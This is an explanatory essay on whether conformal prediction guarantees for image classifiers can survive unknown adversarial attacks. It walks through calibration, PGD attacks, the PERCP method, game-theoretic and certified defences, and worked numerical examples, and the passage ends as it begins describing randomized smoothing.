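# Defending in Advance Against Unknown Adversarial Attacks, and Why Conformal Guarantees Do Not Yet Do It

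## How an adversarial attack breaks a conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a guarantee to a predictive model's output. An ordinary image classifier gives a picture one label, while a conformal classifier returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. The method works with any model, good or bad, and assumes very little about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, and split conformal prediction, the most widely used version today, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

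Conformal prediction assumes only that new inputs come from the same source as the examples used to set it up. An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input at test time to make a trained model err. This violates the assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds. Researchers know several ways to restore it, but these work only for attacks or input changes that the defender has specified beforehand. *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model* (Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such repair and calls defence before the attack is known "an open challenge". The remaining problem is to work out what a defender could truthfully promise about an attack that nobody has seen.

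### Classifiers and attacks

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives each possible label a number between 0 and 1. The numbers add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities, and the label with the highest number is the prediction. Training pushes these numbers towards the right answers on the training examples, but it does not ensure that they match how often the classifier is right. Of the predictions it scores at 0.99, far more than one in a hundred can be wrong.

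Whether a defence works depends on whom it has to work against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the usual name for such a description is a threat model. The goal here is the simplest one: any wrong answer will do. (A targeted attack, by contrast, aims at one particular wrong label.)

Attackers are usually assumed to have white-box access, meaning that they know the model, all its parameters and how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption by Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. Testing against such an attacker also covers less informed ones, because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will survive one with less, but not necessarily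 the other way round. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly explains that white-box testing is popular because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

Capabilities need a limit, because an attacker who may replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog has not fooled anybody. The perturbation region is the collection of all altered versions of an input that the threat model allows. In most of the literature this region is a norm ball, the set of all inputs x′ whose distance from the original x is at most some radius ε:

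‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Researchers measure the distance in different ways. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The radius matters a great deal when comparing results. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier studies of conformal prediction used ℓ2 radii as small as 0.125 on CIFAR images (a standard collection of small photographs), while adversarial defence researchers commonly use 0.5.

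Real attackers do not confine themselves to norm balls, and Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited". They still defend using it in research because it is precise enough for principled work, and because a model that fails within such a small region will almost certainly also fail against a less restricted attacker.

A norm ball around a photograph contains far too many pictures to check one by one, so an attacker has to search it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark attack. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model gives the true label less probability, and the gradient of that loss, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. From a starting point inside the ball, often a random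 one, the attacker repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + γ · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

Each step of PGD moves every pixel by a small amount γ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result is outside the ball, the projection Π brings it back to the nearest point inside. The loss usually stops rising after some tens of steps. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at different pictures but at very similar losses. They took this as good evidence for their conjecture that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that PGD does not find.

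### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is applied after training and does not change the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it roughly as follows.

1. Set aside some labelled examples that the classifier never saw in training. This is the calibration set. A few hundred examples, say 500, is a reasonable size.

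2. Give each calibration example a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a label fits an input badly according to the model. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the true label.

3. Choose the target coverage 1 − α, where coverage means the probability that the final set contains the true label. Sort the n calibration scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold, q.

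4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and put into the prediction set each label whose score is at most q.

With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold q is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.70 and 0.91. Then q = 0.70, and the prediction set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. For a new photograph of a cat, the model gives 0.62 to "cat", 0.31 to "dog", 0.05 to "fox" and 0.02 to all other labels combined. The scores of "cat" and "dog" are 0.38 and 0.69, both under the threshold, so the prediction set is {cat, dog}.

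The 90% comes from counting ranks, and it assumes that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable. This means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, though these are not independent. If the new example's true-label score is ranked together with the 19 calibration scores and there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, which means its rank is from 1 to 18. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. For general n, the same count gives the rounded-up position divided by n + 1, which is never below 1 − α. Without ties, the probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

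The coverage holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, because a poor model yields high calibration scores, and therefore a high threshold and large sets. But the argument requires treating all twenty examples equally, and this can fail even without an attacker. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss the example of calibrating on the training data. The model has already fitted those examples, so their scores are too low, the threshold is too low for fresh inputs, and coverage falls short. That is why the calibration set has to be separate. An attack produces the same mismatch by raising the test score instead of lowering the calibration scores.

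The guarantee is also an average over both calibration sets and test inputs, so the true coverage for a particular calibration set may be above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for this spread implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration examples and about 1.3 with 500. The example with 19 scores therefore shows the mechanism, but 19 scores are too few for a deployed system.

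### The same example under attack

The attacker has white-box access and runs PGD on the cat photograph. The defender's calibration set is clean and the threshold stays at 0.70, so only the test input changes. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) uses this arrangement as its standard setting.

The attack needs no adaptation to work against this score. A common loss for PGD is minus the logarithm of the true label's probability, so raising that loss lowers the probability and raises the score. An attack on the classifier is therefore also an attack on the conformal score, a fact that Carlevaro and colleagues build on. If the altered photograph, which looks the same to a person, gets 0.22 for "cat" and 0.71 for "dog", the score of "cat" rises from 0.38 to 0.78. That puts it past the threshold, so "cat" drops out and the prediction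 set is {dog}.

The attacked set is smaller than the clean one. People normally take a smaller set to mean that the model is more confident, so they would trust the wrong answer more than the right one.

An attack can affect coverage and the top label differently. If the attack had only lowered "cat" to 0.45 and raised "dog" to 0.50, the classifier's top label would have been wrong, but the set {cat, dog} would still have contained the true label. If "cat" had instead fallen to 0.28 and the other labels had each received less, "cat" would have remained the top label but dropped out of the set. A defender therefore cannot infer coverage under attack from robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

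Coverage under attack has a simple expression of its own. Write s(x, y) for the score of label y on input x, and A(x) for the input after attack A. The true label stays in the set when its attacked score is at most q, so

coverage under A = P( s(A(X), Y) ≤ q ) = F_A(q)

where F_A is the distribution function of the attacked scores, that is, the share of attacked examples whose true-label score lies at or below a given value. Conformal calibration chose q so that the *clean* scores fall below it at least 90% of the time. It placed no constraint on F_A. Since the attack raises true-label scores, F_A(q) cannot exceed the clean coverage, and the gap between them is the share of inputs whose score started at or below q and ended above it.

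The 19 scores can illustrate this if they stand in for test inputs. Eighteen of them are at or below the threshold of 0.70. If an attack adds 0.25 to every true-label score (capped at 1), only the 15 that began at 0.45 or less stay within the threshold. If it adds 0.50, only 11 do. The losses come from images with scores near the middle of the range, because the easiest images stay within the threshold even after the attack and the true label of the hardest was already outside the prediction set.

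Real attacks do cause losses of this kind. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, ran ordinary conformal prediction under attack and saw coverage fall drastically below the guaranteed level, even with changes too small to notice. (They define the score the other way round, as agreement instead of disagreement, so that in their notation coverage is the chance that the attacked score stays *above* the threshold. The two forms are equivalent.)

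### Three kinds of unknown attack

"Unknown attack" can mean at least three things, and a defence may handle one of them but fail on another. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly distinguishes the region an attacker may use, such as a norm ball, from the procedure that searches it, such as PGD.

In the mildest case, the attacker uses an attack from a list the defender has written down, but the defender does not know which one. This list, the attack set, names specific algorithms and their settings, perhaps PGD with 100 steps, a one-step variant, and two or three others. The defender can prepare for the worst attack on the list for each image.

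A stronger search inside the same perturbation region is harder to deal with. The attacker still keeps every pixel within 8/255 but finds altered pictures that no listed algorithm finds. This could take a new algorithm, or just the old one with more steps, more restarts or another loss. Carlevaro and colleagues state formally that any practical attack reaches only part of the region, and that adding more attacks enlarges that part but never covers the whole region. They regard the remainder as mostly irrelevant in practice, since an attacker cannot use a picture that no feasible computation would find. But what is feasible changes. Some defences have looked strong only because they distorted the gradients on which PGD relies. The region still contained harmful pictures, and Carlini and colleagues describe how attackers found them by using a different loss or by querying the model without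 gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore sets the standard that a strong defence must withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones.

An attack can also use a new kind of change that falls outside the declared region. Rotating a photograph of a cat by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, yet anyone can still see the cat. Dai and colleagues list spatial distortions, colour shifts, compression effects, simulated weather, and patches that alter one small area without limit. A proof about every point in a norm ball does not cover these changes unless they happen to fall inside the ball. By the field's conventions, an attack outside the ball does not count as breaking the defence because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, resisting it was never part of the defence's claim. That rule is fair for judging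 papers, but it is less comforting to someone who relies on the prediction set, which may be missing the true label whether or not the attack counts.

Dai and Mittal (2022) explain in *Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning* why it is difficult for the defender to simply declare a larger region. A defender may know, for example, that the attacker will "make changes that people do not notice", but have no mathematical description of such changes. The defender then has only approximations, and it is unclear when robustness to them carries over to the actual attack.

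### What an a-priori defence has to achieve

An a-priori defence has a guarantee that covers an attack before anyone has seen it. For conformal prediction, such a defence must meet four requirements.

1. The defender fixes the promise before seeing the attack. Both the procedure and the statement of what it guarantees exist on the day of deployment. Recalibrating after someone discovers a new attack may be excellent practice, but the inputs that arrived in the meantime had no guarantee.

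2. The promise covers attacks that played no part in designing, training or calibrating the defence. There are degrees of this. Covering every possible search inside a norm ball is a real achievement and still leaves out the rotated photograph, so a defender has to state how far the claim reaches.

3. The prediction sets stay informative on clean inputs. A set of all labels is always right and says nothing.

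4. The promise holds against an attacker who knows the defence. An attack designed with such knowledge is an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. The defender may still keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. The single-sample method of Zargarbashi and colleagues depends on this: it adds random noise to each input, its guarantee is an average over that noise, and an attacker can break coverage if the noise is fixed.

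The sets must be informative, because a rule can meet the other three requirements perfectly and still be worthless. Consider a rule that ignores the input and returns all labels with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 90% against every possible attack, including attacks by people who know the rule. Ordinary conformal prediction comes close to this when the model is useless. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

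Liu and colleagues tested three conformal methods under strong attack, on models that had not gone through adversarial training (training a model to classify attacked examples correctly). Coverage was good, but the sets held nearly all the labels, close to 10 on CIFAR-10 and close to 100 on CIFAR-100. On clean images, the same models' sets averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels. Once an attack has driven the true label's probability close to zero, any threshold high enough to include the true label also includes almost every other label. A lower threshold excludes the true label, which is the coverage loss in the cat example.

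It also shows why the requirement specifies clean inputs. A defender who cannot tell an attacked photograph from a clean one has to treat both alike, so any extra caution against attacks also makes the prediction sets larger for clean photographs. Dai and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition of robustness for ordinary classifiers, which they state as a game. The attacker may choose a search knowing the defence, and the defender wins only if the error on attacked inputs and the error on clean inputs both stay below limits set in advance.

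Researchers approach this goal, or argue for a more modest one, in five ways. Carlevaro and colleagues would guarantee coverage against a list of known attacks and add each new attack when someone discovers it. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski would have the defender set a limit on the size of the change and prove coverage for every change within it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. A third group trains the model in the hope that robustness to known changes will carry over to unseen ones. A fourth would put no restriction on the attacker's inputs and let the classifier decline to answer when an input looks doubtful. Dai and colleagues argue for resilience, the view that some new attacks will always get through, so a defence should learn from them as they occur and recover quickly.

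## Guaranteeing coverage against a list of known attacks

Carlevaro and colleagues hold that a guarantee should specify the attacks it covers. Their method, Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction (PERCP), starts from a list of attacks. The defender runs all of them on the calibration set and raises the conformal threshold high enough for the worst one. When a new attack is discovered, the defender adds it to the list and repeats the process.

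### The case for naming the attacks

The main alternative is to guarantee coverage for every picture in the perturbation region. Finding the most harmful picture in a norm ball is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. A defence that covers the whole ball therefore also covers pictures that no practical attack would reach, which makes its prediction sets larger and requires more computation. Carlevaro and colleagues prefer to certify against specific, identified threats, as they take ordinary certification to do.

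They also object that some of the wider guarantees are unfalsifiable. No experiment can test a guarantee about images that no feasible computation can find. Anyone can test a PERCP guarantee by running the listed attacks on fresh labelled images and counting how often the prediction set contains the true label.

This objection is weaker than it looks. A correct proof about every point in the ball needs no experiment to support it, and if the proof were wrong, a batch of altered pictures with too many missing labels would expose the error. Experiments cannot settle whether protection against unreachable pictures was worthwhile. PERCP has a similar difficulty. It calls its guarantee falsifiable because a defender can add a newly discovered attack and correct the threshold. But a new attack contradicts the assumption that attackers use only known attacks, not the theorem, which never covered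 the new attack. A user relies on that assumption as much as on the theorem.

PERCP does have practical advantages. It needs no more access to the network's internals than the attacks do, so it works on large models that verification software cannot handle. Adding an attack changes only the threshold and does not require retraining.

### How PERCP sets the threshold

PERCP's attacker has white-box access and aims for any wrong label, but may use only attacks from the published literature, choosing whichever works best. Each attack on the list includes its settings, so PGD with 100 steps and PGD with 200 steps count as different attacks. Since some settings are real numbers, the full list could be infinite. Carlevaro and colleagues reply that many configurations are ineffective or require too much computation, so a finite list is enough in practice.

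The method relies on attacks raising the true label's score, which they do when the score is 1 minus the label's probability. The paper claims the same for two scores that depend on how the labels rank, but this can fail. Suppose the true label has probability 0.40 and two other labels have 0.50 and 0.10. If an attack changes these to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the true label loses probability but moves from second place to first, so a score based on rank goes down. The defender can fix this by picking the listed attack that gives the true label the highest score, instead of the one that gives it the lowest probability. The two choices are the same when the score is 1 minus the probability.

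The calibration then has four steps.

1. For each calibration example (x, y), run every attack on the list L against the model.

2. Keep the altered picture to which the model gives the true label the lowest probability. Call it x_L.

3. Compute the score s(x_L, y) for every calibration example and take the threshold q_L at the usual position among these scores.

4. For a new input, form the prediction set in the ordinary way, with q_L in place of q.

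The theorem is that, for every attack on the list, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Write X for the original test picture, Y for its label, X̃ for the attacked picture that the defender receives, and X_L for the worst picture that any listed attack would have made from X. The proof is one line:

P( s(X̃, Y) ≤ q_L ) ≥ P( s(X_L, Y) ≤ q_L ) ≥ 1 − α

The left-hand inequality holds because X̃ is one of the candidates from which X_L is the worst. Its score is therefore no higher than that of X_L, and whenever the worst picture stays within the threshold, the actual one does too. The right-hand inequality is the ordinary conformal result. The defender has put every calibration example through the same procedure that turns X into X_L, so the worst-case scores are exchangeable and the argument from ranks applies. The defender never has to compute X_L for a test input,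 which would require the original picture and its label. (The published formula for the threshold leaves out the "+ 1" in n + 1. With 4,500 calibration examples this lowers the guarantee by about 0.02 percentage points.)

Now suppose that the attacker uses an attack C that is not on the list. The picture C(X) is no longer one of the candidates, so its score can be higher than that of X_L, and the left-hand inequality fails. The right-hand inequality is still true, but it concerns pictures that the attacker did not send. What remains is a weaker bound:

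coverage under C ≥ 1 − α − P( s(X_L, Y) ≤ q_L < s(C(X), Y) )

The last term is the share of inputs that C pushes over the threshold but no listed attack does. PERCP does not limit this share. A new attack that does no more damage than the listed ones does not reduce coverage, but a much stronger one can remove almost all of it.

### A small example

If a defender has nine calibration examples and a coverage target of 80%, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. In this example, the defender knows attacks A and B, and attack C appears later.

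| Example | Clean | A | B | Worst of A, B | C | Worst of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
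| 8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Eighth smallest | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Ordinary calibration gives a threshold of 0.50, and PERCP with A and B on the list gives 0.70. If the nine examples are used as test inputs, eight of them stay within 0.70 even when the attacker picks the more harmful of A and B for each picture. Under C, only five do, so coverage drops to 56%. When the defender adds C to the list, the threshold rises to 0.82 and eight of the nine are within it again.

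Raising the threshold also enlarges the prediction sets for clean photographs. If the model gives three labels the probabilities 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, the set has one label at a threshold of 0.50, two at 0.70 and three at 0.82. As a defender adds stronger attacks to the list, the sets grow until they include every label.

### What the experiments found

Carlevaro and colleagues followed the protocol of *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), with 4,500 calibration images, 5,000 test images and a coverage target of 90%. The attack was PGD with 100 steps in an ℓ2 ball, with a radius of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 (10 labels) and 0.02 on CIFAR-100 (100 labels) and TinyImageNet (200 labels). Four of the competing methods guarantee coverage for every change inside the ball. The two RSCP+ variants average over random noise, and the two VRCP variants compute guaranteed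 bounds on the network's output. Each cell gives the coverage, the average number of labels and the average time in seconds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 0.89 / 1.75 / 0.01 | 0.88 / 7.82 / 0.08 | 0.88 / 35.91 / 0.15 |
| RSCP+ | 1.00 / 10.00 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 100.00 / 0.14 | 1.00 / 200.00 / 0.19 |
| RSCP+ (PTT) | 0.96 / 5.92 / 0.11 | 0.93 / 37.91 / 0.14 | 0.93 / 88.63 / 0.21 |
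| VRCP-I | 0.99 / 4.51 / 0.14 | 0.98 / 25.13 / 0.18 | 0.96 / 69.57 / 0.22 |
| VRCP-C | 1.00 / 5.06 / 0.14 | 0.99 / 27.96 / 0.18 | 0.97 / 77.83 / 0.22 |
| PERCP | 0.90 / 1.67 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 4.17 / 0.08 | 0.91 / 12.28 / 0.15 |

PERCP's coverage is on target, as the theorem predicts, because the defender calibrated on the same attack used in the test. It runs as fast as ordinary conformal prediction because the extra work happens once, at calibration. The speed advantage over verification may be larger than this table shows. On their own hardware, Jeary and colleagues took about 0.5 seconds per image to compute their bounds on CIFAR-10 and about 7.2 seconds on a larger CIFAR-100 model.

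The PERCP row has smaller sets than the ordinary method, with 4.17 labels against 7.82 on CIFAR-100 and 12.28 against 35.91 on TinyImageNet. This is a problem because PERCP's sets cannot be smaller on the same model, score and inputs if every listed attack raises the true label's score. In that case PERCP's threshold is at least as high as the ordinary one, and a higher threshold admits every label that a lower one admits. Jeary and colleagues prove the same containment for their own methods, partly by this argument, and their measured sizes agree with it.

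The two figures are too far apart for chance to explain the gap, given reported spreads on CIFAR-100 of ±0.99 and ±0.27. Testing one method on clean images and the other on attacked ones is also unlikely to double or triple the sets, because such a weak attack lowers ordinary conformal prediction's coverage by only about two points. A different classifier or score could easily produce a gap of this size. The ordinary row looks normal next to the 6.70 labels on CIFAR-100 and 38.20 on TinyImageNet that Jeary and colleagues got from the same baseline, which suggests that the PERCP row is the odd one. The reported spread in PERCP's coverage on CIFAR-100, ±0.07, is also several times what samples of this size should produce, although the ordinary row has the same spread there.

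Carlevaro and colleagues do not explain the gap, and describe PERCP's sets as comparable in size to the ordinary ones. Their code is public, so someone could settle the question by running both methods on the same model with the same score. Until then, the gap should not count in favour of PERCP. In such a test, PERCP's sets would presumably be slightly larger than the ordinary ones, because the threshold only has to recover one or two points of coverage.

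The comparison with the other four methods also needs care, because they give a broader guarantee and one would expect larger sets from them. The radius is also tiny, and at more usual radii PERCP's sets are often large. Carlevaro and colleagues ran a second experiment, with several attacks on the list, on models from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the sets averaged 7.08 of 10 labels on the most robust model and all 10 on a model with standard training. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, with a radius of 4/255, the averages were 8.40 on the most robust model and all 1,000 on a standard one. Coverage was at or near the target in most cases, and 100% where the sets held every label. The threshold can restore coverage on any model, but how informative the sets are depends mainly on how robust the model already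 is.

### Choosing from lists as a game

PERCP takes the classifier as given. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the defender choose among several classifiers, and treats the choice as a game. An earlier version, *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (2024), describes the procedure in detail. The attacker's list there has five entries: FGSM (a one-step relative of PGD), PGD itself, SPSA (which estimates gradients by querying the model), the Carlini–Wagner attack (which searches for a small change that causes an error) and leaving the image unchanged. The defender's list includes a normal model and models adversarially trained on particular attacks.

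For each model, the defender computes a separate threshold for every listed attack and keeps the highest. This secures coverage, so the two sides compete over set size, which the attacker wants to increase and the defender to reduce. The defender measures the average set size for every pair of model and attack on held-out images. A hypothetical case with two of each might look like this:

| | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
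|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.4 labels | 2.0 labels |
| Model 2 | 1.9 labels | 1.5 labels |

If the defender always uses model 1, the attacker picks Carlini–Wagner and the sets average 2.0 labels. If the defender always uses model 2, the attacker picks PGD and they average 1.9. The defender does better by drawing model 1 with probability 0.4 and model 2 with probability 0.6, which gives an expected size of 1.7 whatever the attacker picks. This is the defender's half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Against the listed attacks, the equilibrium guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α and the lowest worst-case expected set size that the listed models allow. The attacker must not see the random draw in advance, because an attacker who did could raise the expected size to 1.94. In the medical experiments, the best strategy was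 often a single robust model, which requires no secret draw.

The medical paper's coverage guarantee is slightly narrower than PERCP's. Its proof shows that the highest threshold is high enough for any single listed attack, but does not cover an attacker who tries all the listed attacks on each picture and sends the most harmful result. In the nine-example table, the separate thresholds for A and B are 0.60 and 0.64, so this rule would use 0.64. Eight of the nine examples stay within 0.64 under A alone, and eight under B alone, but only seven do if the attacker chooses between A and B for each picture. PERCP's threshold of 0.70 allows for that choice.

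The medical paper's procedure for the game also computes every attack on the normal model and then applies the altered pictures to the other models. The list therefore does not include white-box attacks aimed directly at the model in use.

Luo and colleagues compared defenders who know which listed attack is coming with defenders who do not. On abdominal CT images with 11 labels, the normal model's prediction sets for clean images averaged 1.27 labels when the defender knew the images were clean, and 5.01 when the threshold had to allow for all five possibilities. For a model trained on PGD, the average was 1.24 in both cases. With a good model, this kind of uncertainty can therefore add little or nothing to the size of the sets. But "unknown" here means one of five attacks that the defender has already run, and the guarantee in the 2026 paper likewise covers only attacks "contained within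 a known attack space".

### Calibrating for an unknown strength

A defender may know the type of attack but not its strength. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025; later at ICML 2026) examines this case. The defender attacks the calibration set with strength ε_cal, and the attacker later uses an unknown strength ε_test. If the two are equal, calibration and test examples are exchangeable again and coverage is on target. If they differ, coverage misses the target by an amount that depends on the difference.

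They show that coverage rises, or at least does not fall, as ε_cal increases with ε_test fixed. They then give up on hitting the target exactly and ask for coverage within a tolerance β on either side, for example between 87% and 93% for a target of 90%. Under smoothness assumptions and for small attacks, this holds for a whole interval of test strengths, whose length is

β / (G · d)

where G measures how steeply the model's probability for the true label responds to changes in the input, and d is the density of the calibration scores around the threshold. If G is large, a slightly stronger attack moves the scores a long way, and if d is large, many scores are close enough to the threshold to cross it. With β = 0.03, G = 3 and d = 0.5, for instance, the interval has length 0.02.

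The formula does not contain ε_cal, so calibrating on a stronger attack moves the interval towards stronger test attacks without making it longer. Attacks weaker than the interval matter less because they leave coverage above 93%. The prediction sets are then less informative, but the guarantee still holds. The defender therefore gets at least 87% coverage for every attack strength up to the top of the interval, and can raise the top by accepting larger sets.

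This guarantee extends slightly beyond a list of known attacks because it covers strengths on which the defender never calibrated, but the attacks still differ only in strength. Qian and Xing prove their results for ℓ2 changes, while their experiments use ℓ∞ FGSM for both calibration and testing. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who uses the same strength as FGSM but searches more effectively for a harmful change.

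### Attacks that are not on the list

The smallest departure from the list is a listed attack run for more steps. Carlevaro and colleagues calibrated PERCP on PGD with 1, 10 and 100 steps, and on the most effective of these for each image. The most effective attack needed the largest prediction sets, so a defender who had listed only the one-step version would have set the threshold too low. Beyond 100 steps the difference may be small, since PGD's loss usually levels off after a few tens of steps.

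Changing the attack algorithm can matter more. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, PERCP's sets averaged 1.00 label when both calibration and testing used PGD, and 1.92 when both used the Carlini–Wagner attack. The experiment did not include calibrating on one attack and testing on the other, the most relevant comparison here. But the set sizes suggest that a defender who listed only PGD would have had very small sets and a threshold too low for Carlini–Wagner.

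Random restarts can push coverage below the guaranteed level even when the attacker uses an algorithm on the list. Suppose the list contains PGD from one random starting point, and that on one image in ten, each start has a 5% chance of finding a perturbation that removes the true label from the prediction set. On all other images, the starting point makes no difference. A single run then lowers coverage by half a percentage point, which calibration accounts for. An attacker who runs PGD from 50 starting points and keeps the best result succeeds on 92% of those vulnerable images, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, and coverage falls from 90% to about 81%.

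These numbers are invented, and restarts may help much less in practice. Mądry and colleagues found that runs from many starting points ended at very similar losses. The defender can also put "the best of 50 runs" on the list, but the attacker can then use 500. The difference in computation favours the attacker, who needs to run the search only on the pictures worth attacking, while the defender has to run it on every calibration example. Carlevaro and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and note that the computation needed for the defence grows in proportion to the size of the calibration set.

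It is harder to see how a longer list would deal with an attacker who has a different goal. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, introduce the Optimal Size Attack (OPSA), which tries to make prediction sets large. It looks for a change δ within the allowed radius that maximises

Σₖ σ( ( fₖ(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) ) / T )

Here fₖ is the model's raw output for label k, before conversion into a probability, y is the true label, and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. When T is small, the sum roughly counts the labels that the model ranks above the true one. Any probability threshold low enough to include the true label also includes those labels, so the attack makes any set that contains the true label large. The attacker does not need to know the threshold or the target coverage. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a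 reduced version of ImageNet, Bao and colleagues found that OPSA produced larger sets than existing attacks did.

PERCP's theorem is little help here. Suppose two attacks both lower the probability of "cat" to 0.10. The first gives the remaining 0.90 to "dog", and the second gives 0.15 to each of six other labels. The score of "cat" is 0.90 in both cases, so PERCP treats the attacks as equally harmful. At a threshold of 0.90, both prediction sets contain "cat" and the guarantee holds, but the first set has two labels and the second has seven.

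Carlevaro and colleagues propose adding new attacks to the list as they appear. This restores coverage from then on if the new attack is a longer search, more restarts or a new algorithm, but it does not undo the damage from an attack on set size. If OPSA lowers coverage, adding it raises the threshold and makes the sets even larger. If OPSA doesn't lower coverage, adding it changes nothing. The game version may handle this better, because it chooses models by set size and could include OPSA among the attacker's options. Bao and colleagues' own response is to train a model on OPSA.

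A list of known attacks would protect against undiscovered ones only if there were reason to believe that none of those will do much more damage than the worst attack on the list. PERCP's threat model excludes undiscovered attacks by assuming that the attacker has complete knowledge of the classifier but cannot invent a new search. PERCP acknowledges that the method is therefore "currently not designed for a-priori defense, which remains an open challenge".

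## Guaranteeing coverage for every change within a declared limit

A defender who cannot list every attack can instead declare a limit on how much an attack may alter a picture. It is often possible to prove the most that any change within that limit can raise the true label's score. Raising the threshold by that amount preserves coverage against every algorithm that stays within the limit, including those not yet invented.

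This comes much closer to an a-priori defence than a list does. The defender fixes the guarantee before deployment and runs no attack to obtain it, so it still holds against new methods of searching for attacks within the limit. Knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker either, provided that any random noise the defence uses stays unpredictable. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, attribute the interest in such proofs to the failure of popular defences against more sophisticated attacks. The real difficulties are keeping the prediction sets small and choosing a limit that attackers will stay within, rather than the unfalsifiability that Carlevaro and colleagues attribute to such guarantees.

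### Adding noise so that scores change slowly

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, proposed the first method of this kind, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). Suppose that no allowed change can raise any label's score by more than some number M. Then, for a clean picture x and its attacked version x̃,

s(x, y) ≤ q  implies  s(x̃, y) ≤ q + M

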